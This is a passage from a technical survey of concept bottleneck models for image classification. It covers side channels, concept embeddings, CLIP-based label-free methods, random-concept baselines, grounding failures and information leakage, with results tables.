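The bound holds only when all relations are linear, the inputs and noise are normally distributed, and the weights are scaled conveniently. The bottleneck model also gets two separate sets of examples, one for each regression, while the standard model gets one set of the same size. Most importantly, the target depends on the input only through the concepts. This assumption makes the concept set complete, and it is why the bound never exceeds 1 when there are no more concepts than input numbers. The calculation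 can therefore help explain why a bottleneck did well on the knees, where the concepts are few and closely tied to the grade, but it doesn't show that a bottleneck is harmless when the concepts are incomplete.

### Side channels

One remedy for an incomplete set is to add more concepts, which makes the explanation longer. Another is to let some information reach the final predictor without passing through the concepts. This extra route is a side channel, and the model becomes

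ŷ = *f*(*g*(*x*), *h*(*x*)),

where *h*(*x*) is a set of numbers that the network computes from the image and that have no names. Training can put anything useful for the target into them.

Letting information bypass the concepts can raise accuracy substantially. Hill and colleagues tested a bottleneck that uses the features of a trained network, with and without a side channel, a second predictor that works directly on those features and adds its result to that of the concepts. The side channel raised accuracy from 65% to 73% on the bird images, and from 16% to 52% on computer-generated pictures of kitchens, where the task is to name the recipe that the visible ingredients belong to.

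With a side channel, the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction, and interventions are harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel, *h*(*x*), may itself carry information about a concept. If a radiologist sets "bone spur" to zero, evidence of the spur may still affect the grade through *h*(*x*). In that case, the new grade doesn't show what the model would have predicted without the spur.

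Debot and Marra propose the Sidechannel Independence Score to measure how much a model relies on its side channel. The score is the share of images for which the prediction stays the same when they replace the side channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the image. Scores below 100% are harder to interpret, because for a yes-or-no target the predictions with and without the side channel will often agree by chance.

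They found low scores for models trained only for accuracy, even on a digit-addition task where the concepts were sufficient and the final predictor was flexible enough to add the digits. The usual loss doesn't discourage a network from using the side channel, so the network may use it even when it doesn't need to.

To remedy this, they tested a training penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. One of their models predicts from a photograph whether a celebrity is young, using a weighted sum of named concepts and unnamed numbers. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights were on the unnamed numbers. Adding it shifted the largest weights to concepts such as "gray hair" and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

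Whether the loss of accuracy stays small depends on the task and on the final predictor. In the digit-addition task, the answer cannot be computed as a weighted sum of the concepts. Models restricted to such a sum could be accurate only by depending entirely on the side channel.

### Concept embeddings

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tried to recover accuracy without a side channel. They object that the numbers in such a channel belong to no concept, and they found that adding them makes interventions much less effective. Their concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector (a list of numbers) rather than the single score used in an ordinary bottleneck.

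For each concept *i*, the network computes two vectors from the image. One, c_i⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, c_i⁻, represents it as absent. A small scoring function turns the pair into a probability p_i that the concept is present, and training compares this probability with the concept label. The model then mixes the two vectors:

c_i = p_i · c_i⁺ + (1 − p_i) · c_i⁻.

The final predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. To intervene on a concept, a person sets its probability p_i to 1 or 0, which selects one of its two vectors. Training prepares the model for this by randomly replacing some of the probabilities with the true labels.

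Suppose "black wing" has a probability of 0.9 in two photographs, and its vector for "absent" is (−1, 0) in both. If the vector for "present" is (2, 1) in the first photograph and (0, 3) in the second, the mixtures are (1.7, 0.9) and (−0.1, 2.7). A person who reads the scores sees 0.9 both times, but the final predictor receives different numbers and may predict different species. An intervention doesn't remove this difference, because the vector for "present" still comes from the image.

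Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report task accuracy as good as or better than that of standard networks without concepts. One of their tests has 256 classes of celebrity photographs but only six yes-or-no concepts. These allow 64 combinations, too few to tell the classes apart, so any accuracy beyond that limit has to come from additional information in the vectors.

Hill and colleagues present their concept embedding model as a way to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. Later measurements suggest that the trade-off remains but is harder to see. In the experiment with digit sums, the model was right 92% of the time, although predictions based on the two concepts alone could be right at most about 27% of the time.

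Saralajew and colleagues found that a concept embedding model named the right species in 76.9% of the bird photographs. A new predictor fitted to the model's concept scores alone was right in 69.7%, and one fitted to the full vectors in 75.0%. When the concepts were labeled for each photograph instead of each species, the model reached 67.5% and a predictor using only its scores reached 52.2%. The vectors therefore held information that a person reading the scores cannot see. Debot and Marra accordingly treat the vectors as a side channel.

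### The gap in 2026

In comparisons from 2026, the accuracy gap is about one percentage point or less on many datasets, but it remains large where the concepts are few and coarse. Hill and colleagues trained all the models below on the output of the frozen image part of CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Concepts | Black box | Concept bottleneck | Concept embedding |
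|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two digits | 2 | 94 | 23 | 92 |
| 48 combinations of shape and colours | 5 | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| 200 bird species | 32 | 80 | 65 | 76 |
| 50 kinds of animal | 74 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| 10 recipes in kitchens | 20 | 67 | 66 | 66 |
| 1,000 classes of ImageNet | 55 | 77 | 77 | 79 |

The bird concepts here describe only whether each body part is light or dark, which helps explain the 15-point loss in accuracy. Another bottleneck, with concepts proposed by a language model, matched the black box's 80% accuracy on the same photographs.

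The ordinary bottleneck lost no accuracy on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, but its graded scores must have leaked far more information than the concepts they were named for. The 55 concepts are broad categories such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle", taken from a hierarchy of word meanings. In a strict hierarchy, 55 categories can sort the 1,000 classes into at most 56 groups with different concept labels, so perfect yes-or-no scores would identify the right class about 6% of the time. The real hierarchy has some overlaps, which raise this limit, but it remains far below the bottleneck's 77% accuracy.

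The same is true of the shapes. If every colour counts as either light or dark, the five concepts allow eight combinations for 48 classes, so predictions from perfect yes-or-no scores would be right about 17% of the time. The model reached 78%. A bottleneck model that matches a black box may therefore be relying on something other than its named concepts. One can often check this by working out how accurate predictions from perfect concept scores would be.

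Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, instead start from the black-box model and look for concepts that would reproduce its answers. They draw on a large pool of patterns that a network has found in unlabeled images, and add patterns to the bottleneck one at a time, choosing those that best explain where the bottleneck's answers still differ from the black box's. Over six image datasets, the resulting model was on average 0.4 points less accurate than the black box and used 145 concepts. It was more accurate than the black box at classifying 102 kinds of flower, and within two points of it for both ten breeds of dog and seven kinds of skin lesion.

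The skin lesions needed by far the most concepts. The model had to use 135 to reach 90% of its own full accuracy, while 27 or fewer were enough for the dogs. The concepts are named only after they are selected, and Stammer and colleagues say that a person should still check the names. Their result shows that a fairly small number of patterns can replace the black box's internal numbers, but it does not establish whether people can name each pattern correctly. Because the method imitates the black box, it will also copy any accidental regularity that the black box relies on.

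Some bottleneck models are now more accurate than the black-box models in the same study. In *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) also build on CLIP, training a separate component for each concept to select the relevant parts of the image. In tests on ten sets of images, including the birds and CIFAR-100, their model was more accurate than both a simple classifier on CLIP's frozen output and a version in which they also adjusted CLIP itself. This held whether they trained on one image per class or on all the training images.

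Neither of those black-box models has the selecting components, so the advantage may come from the extra trainable parts rather than the concepts. The training also raises the scores of all concepts that belong to an image's class and lowers the rest, whatever the image shows, so it has the same weakness as the species labels for the birds.

In most of these comparisons, the bottleneck model and the black box use the same pretrained network, which is left unchanged. This is a fair way to isolate how much accuracy the bottleneck loses, but it doesn't show how far either model is from the best classifier one could build for the task by retraining the whole network.

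## Where do concepts come from when nobody has labelled them?

Many recent concept bottleneck models don't use hand-made concept labels, because few image datasets have them and they are expensive to produce. The original attribute labels for the bird photographs took about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers. ImageNet has over a million training images, and one of the models below uses 4,505 concepts for it. Labelling every image for every concept would take more than four billion answers. For x-rays, radiologists would have to give the answers.

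Knab and colleagues distinguish semantics from grounding, which hand-made labels provide together. Semantics means choosing the concepts and defining them. Grounding means connecting each concept to patterns in the images so that the model can detect it. For a model that recognises highways from above, choosing "on-ramps" as a concept is semantics, and learning what on-ramps look like is grounding. A model can have a sensible list of concepts but detect them badly, or detect a pattern reliably but give it the wrong name.

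Without concept labels, researchers can work top-down, by listing concepts and then finding a way to detect them, or bottom-up, by finding recurring patterns in the images and then naming them.

### Scoring phrases with a vision-language model

The top-down route became much easier with vision-language models such as CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn an image or a phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers. Both embeddings have the same length. Training brings the embeddings of an image and its own text closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs apart. Afterwards, the embedding of a phrase such as "black wing" can serve as a concept detector without further training. The usual concept score for an image *x* and a phrase *t* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, I(*x*) and T(*t*):

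score = I(*x*) · T(*t*) / (‖I(*x*)‖ ‖T(*t*)‖).

To calculate the score, we multiply the two embeddings number by number, add up the results, and divide by the product of the embeddings' vector lengths. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In practice, the scores cover only a small part of this range. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* that the scores for a given concept and dataset may run from about 0.1 to 0.3, so a score of 0.25 means little by itself. They therefore rescale each concept's scores so that the lowest in the training images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the scores run from 0.1 to 0.3, a score of 0.25 becomes 0.75. The result is easier to read, but it isn't a probability, because even if no training image shows a chimney,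 the one that fits "chimney" best still gets a 1.

The formula also scores phrases for things that no photograph could show. "Sweet taste" is invisible, but its embedding probably lies near those of cakes and ripe fruit. A model could use this score to recognise cakes, and the explanation would then include something that nobody can check in the image.

### Post-hoc, label-free and LaBo bottlenecks

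Three methods from 2022 and 2023 shaped most later work. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) convert a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. They remove its last layer, which assigns the classes, and leave the rest unchanged. They then compute concept scores from the network's embedding and train a new weighted sum to predict the classes from those scores. Because the new model computes its predictions from the concept scores, it is not a post-hoc explanation of the old network, despite the name.

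One version of the method learns the concepts from images in another dataset. It finds a direction for each concept as Kim and colleagues do, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. The concept score measures how far a new image's embedding extends in that direction. On skin lesions, a model using eight concepts from a separate medical dataset gave a malignant lesion a higher score than a benign one about 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original network.

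The other version feeds phrases to CLIP's text encoder, so it works only if the network is CLIP's own image encoder. The phrases come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that a cat has whiskers and four legs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable at representing specialist concepts, such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the database with a language model and made the method work with any image network. For each class, they used three separate prompts to ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt included two worked examples. They ran every prompt twice and pooled the answers.

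The pooled list is large and noisy, so they filter it. They delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases that are nearly the name of a class (since "this is a lemon because it is a lemon" would be a useless explanation), and near-duplicates of other phrases. They also delete concepts that get low CLIP scores even on the best-fitting training images, since those concepts probably don't occur in the data.

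Next, they compute CLIP's score for every pair of remaining phrase and training image. These scores replace human labels. On top of the chosen network, the researchers train one unit per concept so that its values track CLIP's scores for the phrase across the images. To measure the match, they centre both sets of values and then cube them, which gives the most weight to images where the concept is especially strong. If a unit's values still match CLIP's scores poorly on held-out images, they drop the concept.

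The last step is a sparse linear layer, a weighted sum in which most weights are exactly zero. Training penalises the size of the weights, so a concept keeps a non-zero weight only if it reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty so that each class kept 25 to 35 concepts.

LaBo, by Yang and colleagues (2023), also starts from a language model's list. According to *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024), LaBo shortens the list with submodular optimisation, where a concept adds less value the more it resembles those already chosen. It then uses CLIP's scores directly, so it depends on CLIP, like the phrase version of the post-hoc method.

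The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the post-hoc and label-free methods used the same version of CLIP's image encoder.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier on CLIP's output | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Post-hoc, concepts from labelled images | 77.7 | 52.0 |
| Post-hoc, concepts from phrases | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| Post-hoc, phrases and a side channel | 87.4 | 69.1 |
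| Label-free | 86.4 | 65.1 |

The side channel recovers most of the accuracy lost in the post-hoc model. The label-free model came fairly close to the original network's accuracy without a side channel, reaching 72.0% on ImageNet compared with 76.1%. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, it was the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet.

The lists had obvious faults. Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" and "location" among the label-free concepts. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, object that language-model lists such as LaBo's include things like the taste of food. They also point out that someone who writes a list without looking at the images can't know what varies in a particular dataset, or which features the image encoder captures.

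### Finding patterns first and naming them afterwards

Gong and colleagues therefore begin with the encoder. Their model, PCBM-ReD, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a stock of patterns and rebuilds each image's embedding from only a few of them. Written as a formula,

I(*x*) ≈ *V* · *u*(*x*),

where the columns of *V* are the patterns and *u*(*x*) says how much of each pattern the image contains. Most entries of *u*(*x*) are zero. If the method works as hoped, each pattern corresponds to something recognisable, such as an orange beak.

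Naming a pattern starts with collecting the images in which it is strongest. A model that accepts images and text describes the features of each image that help identify its category, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate phrases. The language model then rates the phrases, with instructions to give high ratings only to those that name visible properties, help tell the classes apart and don't describe the background.

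The pool still contains overlapping phrases. The researchers select from it one phrase at a time, each time taking the one that most improves the reconstruction of the image embeddings from the phrases' text embeddings. Finally, they write each image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few selected phrases,

I(*x*) ≈ Σ_j w_j · T(t_j),

and discard what is left over. The weights w_j are the concept scores. This differs from cosine scoring when phrases overlap. "Black wing" and "dark wing" would both get high cosines for a crow, while here one of them can account for nearly all of what they share, and the other gets a weight near zero.

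The original patterns no longer appear in this last formula. They were used to suggest phrases, which CLIP's text encoder then grounds, as in LaBo.

Across 11 image tasks, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for LaBo and 87.4% for an ordinary classifier on the same CLIP embeddings. On one of these tasks, the satellite image collection RESISC45, PCBM-ReD reached 93.3%, compared with 91.2% for LaBo and 95.0% for the ordinary classifier. It trailed the ordinary classifier by more only on the skin lesion task. Gong and colleagues suspect that general-purpose models lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumours precisely, and the same could be true of satellite images.

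Thirty-nine volunteers rated explanations for ordinary photographs on whether the concepts were visible, fitted the image and had a causal link to the prediction. They preferred PCBM-ReD's explanations to those from a language model's list. Some of the published examples are still odd. For a correctly recognised Tibetan terrier, the concept that contributed most was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

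Naming is the weak point of the bottom-up route. An earlier method, discover-then-name, also finds patterns with a sparse autoencoder, then names each one with the closest match from a large vocabulary. Byrman et al. (2025) reproduced it in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* and found that many active patterns did not seem to match their names. Their improved naming gave concepts that people found easier to interpret, but accuracy was slightly lower.

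### Captions in place of concept scores

A caption bottleneck uses written descriptions of an image instead of a list of concepts. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a model that accepts images and text writes several descriptions of each image, usually five. A program replaces class names and broader category terms with neutral words such as "the object". A separately trained text classifier then predicts the class from the descriptions alone, and the researchers average its results over the descriptions.

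The classifier never receives the image, and its training can't alter the captions, so there are no finely graded scores that could carry extra information. But the captions may depend on more than what is visible. A captioning model that recognises a blue jay could describe the species' typical plumage even where a branch hides the wing. Deleting the words "blue jay" afterwards would leave that description in the caption.

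The text classifier is itself a deep network, so the researchers find out which phrases matter by deleting a phrase from a caption and measuring how much the score of the correct class falls. Within each class, they group phrases with similar meanings and rank the groups by their total drop in score. The top groups become the class's concepts.

Caption bottlenecks correctly classified 76.9% of bird photographs by species and 73.9% of ImageNet images. They reached 84.2% on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, compared with 94.4% for the label-free method. The descriptions probably leave out small differences between flowers that an image network can use.

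Cagliyan and colleagues also tested whether changing a caption changes the prediction in a sensible way. For each of three datasets, they took the test images from the 20 classes with the most errors. They added the top-ranked concept of each image's true class to its caption and ran the same classifier again.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% | 12.2 |
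| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% | 13.0 |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% | 13.8 |

The gains show that a single phrase can strongly affect the prediction, but not how much a person could improve the model by correcting its captions. Choosing the phrase requires already knowing the right class, and the ranking favours phrases that raise that class's score. The procedure also adds the phrase whether or not the image shows the property it describes. A phrase taken from a wrong class would probably pull predictions towards that class in the same way.

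### What random concepts can achieve

Papers on most of these methods cite high task accuracy as a sign that the concepts are good. The main objection is that, with enough concepts, a model can be accurate even if the concepts mean nothing.

Suppose an image's embedding has only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the best way to recognise a crow is to compute 3*a*. Someone builds a bottleneck with two arbitrary scores, calling 2*a* + *b* "black wing" and *a* − *b* "long beak". Adding the two scores gives 3*a*. The bottleneck model therefore recognises crows as well as the original model, and its explanation gives the wing and the beak equal weight, although neither score measures anything about wings or beaks.

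Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let the embedding have *d* numbers, and let the *k* concept scores be weighted sums of them with random weights. Take any classifier that is a weighted sum of the embedding, with weights *w*. If a new weighted sum of the random scores imitates it as well as possible, the expected squared error is at most

λ_max · (1 − *k*/*d*) · ‖*w*‖² if *k* < *d*, and 0 if *k* ≥ *d*,

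where λ_max is the largest variance of the embedding in any direction. The bound falls steadily as *k* grows. Once there are as many random scores as numbers in the embedding, the imitation is perfect.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that fewer random scores may be enough, because the embeddings of real images tend to occupy only a small part of the embedding space. On CIFAR-100, they found that accuracy rose towards that of the unrestricted network as they added random scores. Post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBM bottlenecks were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

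For PCBM-ReD, Gong and colleagues tried classifying images without any training, by comparing their embeddings with the embeddings of the class names. The embeddings rebuilt from concepts gave 69.7% accuracy on average, the same as CLIP's original embeddings. The rebuilt embeddings therefore keep nearly all the information that matters for the classes, and the model would be accurate even if some phrases described the images wrongly.

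### Limiting the concepts for each class

Srivastava and colleagues propose to compare models only when they use the same small number of concepts. Their measure is the number of effective concepts per class, abbreviated NEC. It counts the non-zero weights in the final predictor and divides by the number of classes:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights) / (number of classes).

They recommend about 5 concepts per class, so that a person can look at all of them. Many models use far more. In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the experiments on post-hoc bottlenecks and generally confirmed that these keep most of the original accuracy and don't need labelled concept images. But their CIFAR-10 model had about 500 non-zero weights for 10 classes, or about 50 concepts per class, according to Bénard and colleagues.

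Showing only the five most important concepts of such a model doesn't solve the problem, because the others still affect the result. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.1% of those made by their own model, VLG-CBM, which they had trained with a limit of five.

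The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model at an NEC of 5. The image network is CLIP's in the first four columns and one already trained to recognise these bird species in the last.

| Bottleneck | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | Birds, bird network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6 | 29.5 | 18.0 | 25.4 | 68.9 |
| Label-free | 84.1 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 31.4 | 53.5 |
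| LaBo | 78.7 | 44.8 | 24.3 | 42.0 | – |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 | 65.7 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 75.8 |

With CLIP, the limit clearly separates the random scores from VLG-CBM's. LaBo may be at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed for such a limit and the researchers had to fit a sparse layer to its scores.

In the last column, the random bottleneck reached 68.9% with five scores per species, well above the label-free model. The bird network's output is already organised by species, so even random mixtures of it carry a lot of information about the answer. A low NEC makes an explanation short, but high accuracy at a low NEC does not prove that the concepts match their names. *Clarity*, a 2026 study of how design choices affect the meaning of concepts, likewise states in its abstract that objective evaluation remains limited, particularly for methods that rely on sparsity to make a model interpretable.

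NEC also counts concepts for one class at a time. With 200 species and five concepts each, the final predictor has 1,000 weights, and explaining why the model chose a crow over the 199 other species can involve many more than five concepts.

### Labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM differs from the label-free method mainly in how it ties concepts to images. Both start with a language model's list of concepts for each class, but VLG-CBM then uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around the matching parts of an image. If the detector finds a "black wing" with enough confidence, VLG-CBM labels that concept "present" in the photograph. Srivastava and colleagues drop concepts that the detector never finds, which should remove most of those that can't be seen in a photograph. They then train the concept predictor on these yes-or-no labels, partly with images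 cropped to a single box.

A box shows where the evidence is, so a person can check it. But the detector searches each photograph only for the concepts listed for that photograph's class. If "black wing" is on the crow's list and not on the blackbird's, every blackbird gets the label "absent", even if its wings are black. The concept predictor can then do well by recognising the species first, as with the majority vote on the bird labels.

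Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the grounding on computer-generated pictures of a single shape, such as a red striped square, whose true concepts they knew. A fixed rule determines which of 36 classes a picture belongs to from its true concepts. They applied this rule to each model's concept scores and compared the result with that of the model's own learned final predictor.

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy, learned final predictor | Accuracy, fixed rule |
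|---|---|---|
| True labels, a quarter of them flipped at random | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP scores (label-free) | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictors were almost perfect in every case, while the fixed rule applied to VLG-CBM's scores did little better than the 2.8% accuracy expected from guessing. VLG-CBM's concept accuracy was still 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture. The detector had learned from photographs and struggled with plain shapes on a white background. The result therefore shows how badly the grounding can fail unnoticed, but it doesn't measure how often the grounding fails on photographs of birds.

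The first row shows that wrong labels are not always harmful. Random errors largely cancel out in training because they don't depend on anything in the image, but systematic errors do not. If a labelling model marks "boat" whenever there is water, the concept predictor learns to predict "boat" whenever it detects water.

Grounding with images from another dataset can fail in a similar way. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a post-hoc bottleneck on abstract patterns that showed the right colours and textures. It recognised 98% of the concepts on such patterns but only 77% on the pictures of shapes, and the fixed rule was right for 21% of the pictures. The researchers suggest training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart, a check that needs no concept labels for the new images. In their tests, the easier the sets were to tell apart, the worse the concepts transferred,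 with a correlation above 0.9.

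## Do the concept scores mean what their names say?

Suppose a concept predictor gives "black wing" a score of 0.61 in every photograph of a crow and 0.64 in every photograph of a grackle, another black bird. A person would read both scores as meaning that the wing is probably black. But the final predictor could subtract 0.625 from the score and multiply the result by 400, which gives −6 for crows and +6 for grackles. The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.2% and 99.8% that the bird is a grackle. The final predictor can therefore use the "black wing" score to distinguish the two species, even though both have black wings.

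Researchers call this extra information "leakage", and joint training can easily produce it. Because the concept label is "present" for both species, lowering the crows' score from 0.64 to 0.61 raises their concept loss, but only by about 0.05. With the λ of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for the birds, this adds 0.0005 to the combined loss. Telling crows from grackles with certainty, instead of guessing, lowers the target loss by about 0.69.

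### Two kinds of leakage and how to measure them

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage about the target from leakage between concepts. In the example, the "black wing" score leaks information about the target, the species. If "long tail" is also a concept, and grackles have long tails while crows don't, the wing score also leaks information about the tail. Where black wings and long tails often occur together in real birds, the true wing label will carry some information about tails, and so will an accurate wing score. Only information beyond what the true label carries counts as leakage.

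To measure the excess, Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces the uncertainty about *b*. The total uncertainty about *b* is its entropy, H(b). For a concept *i* with true label c_i and score s_i, the leakage about the target *y* is

max(0, [I(s_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

With equal numbers of crows and grackles, there is one bit of uncertainty about the species. The true label is "present" for both, so it provides zero bits of information about the species, while the score provides the full bit. The leakage is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value.

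The measure of leakage between concepts *i* and *j* compares how much their scores share with how much their true labels share:

max(0, I(s_i; s_j) / √(H(s_i) H(s_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j))).

These measures can reveal differences that accuracy doesn't. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both models had 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy. The researchers then gave each final predictor the true concepts. The model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a final predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Its final predictor relied on something in the scores that the true concepts don't contain. Both leakage measures were higher for this model. Across eight test settings, the correlation between leakage about the target and this shortfall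 ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

The measures require true concept labels, so they can't be used on a model whose concepts have none. They can also miss leakage. If a score predicts its own concept badly but carries extra information about the target, the two effects may cancel out.

Parisini and colleagues found four conditions that increase leakage: a small λ, scores that can vary more freely than the labels (logits more so than probabilities), missing concepts, and a final predictor that is too simple for the task. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a weighted sum when the task needed a more flexible rule increased it in 7 of 9. A larger λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and a λ above about 10 could stop the model from learning the target properly. In concept embedding models, a larger λ increased the leakage between concepts, because each concept's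 vector came to hold more information about the other concepts.

### Bottlenecks that work with the wrong concepts

Leakage can occur even when the concept predictor never learns from the target, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so both concepts were always absent, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. A model using the true concept labels could therefore only guess, with 50% accuracy. But when they trained the concept predictor first, froze it, and then trained the final predictor on its scores, the model was right 69% of the time.

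The scores were useful because they still varied from image to image. A network's probability for a concept depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it also reflects other differences between images. Here the "is a 4" score largely followed the main direction of variation among the digits, with a correlation of −0.72. A classifier using only an image's position along this direction could tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

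Joint training further encourages leakage, especially when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time. The target was whether at least two were present, but the bottleneck included only two of the concepts. The true labels for those two determine the target when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the target depends on the missing concept, so accuracy from the two labels alone can't exceed 75%. The joint model exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores also carried enough information about the missing concept to rank a case with it above a case without it about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

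The researchers then added an unnamed unit to the bottleneck, hoping it would represent the missing concept and stop the named scores from leaking information. It represented the concept in some training runs but not others, and the named scores kept leaking information.

The knee x-rays gave a similar result. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models with a single concept instead of ten, repeating the test for each concept. They compared each model with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the range of errors in the predicted grade.

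| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With any one of the ten concepts, the joint model predicted the grade almost as well as with all ten, and much better than a predictor given that concept's true value. Its single score must have carried a general estimate of severity. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. The sequential models performed about as well as the predictor given the true value, but were slightly better for nine of the ten concepts, which fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that sequential training can also leak information.

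Park ran a harsher test in 2026 by training models on shuffled concept labels, which no longer mean anything. If a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to the level expected from guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell to about that level for models with yes/no scores and for Park's own model with hidden classes. The label-free model was almost as accurate as with the true labels, which agrees with the high accuracy of random concepts described in the previous section.

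### Which part of the image affects a score

A score can also match its label for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues applied three heatmap methods to the concept predictor to find out which pixels affect each concept score. The heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the methods marked the leg for "leg colour". The same happened in joint and independent models, so the target's influence on the concept predictor cannot be the only cause.

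*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that models could predict a concept about a part of a bird without that part being visible. In one photograph of a sparrow, the concept was a bill shorter than the head. Concepts with similar scores often had similar heatmaps, even when they described different parts of the body. Raman and colleagues examined the problem further in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes their work as showing that concept scores may not be based on the part of the image where the concept is located.

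Heatmaps are weak evidence on their own, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heatmap methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. But their result fits evidence from Saralajew and colleagues that models trained on the species labels recognise the species first, and that evidence does not rely on heatmaps.

The leakage measures don't detect this fault. If a model recognises a crow by its head and then scores "black wing" as present, the score matches the species label exactly and contains no excess information. Someone reading the explanation can't tell that the model didn't use the wing to produce the score.

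### Yes/no scores and fewer concepts

Rounding concept scores of 0.61 and 0.64 to "yes" removes the difference that separates crows from grackles. This can greatly reduce accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that, on an artificial task with uninformative concepts, a model with graded scores reached 85.6% accuracy and one with yes/no scores reached 49.5%.

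The drawback is lower accuracy when the concepts don't cover everything the task needs. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes how Havasi and colleagues tried to recover some of that accuracy in 2022. Their model predicts the concepts one at a time, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones. This lets it use the correlations between concepts in a visible way, rather than encoding them in the decimals of a score. They also added a side channel of unnamed yes/no values for information the concepts leave out.

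Predicting concepts in sequence is slow, and correcting one concept then requires repeated sampling to work out its effect on the others. The side channel has the usual drawbacks for explanation and intervention, as *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also points out.

Researchers disagree about whether yes/no scores stop leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained yes/no models as free of leakage by definition, and their leakage measures were close to zero for these models. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, trained models on meaningless concepts, each made by randomly splitting the space of digit images in two. With 100 such concepts, the models could distinguish odd from even digits with 78% accuracy using yes/no values and 92% using graded scores. The two positions are compatible because one yes/no value can carry at most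 one bit, and may carry no more than its true label does, but a hundred of them together can still describe an image in some detail.

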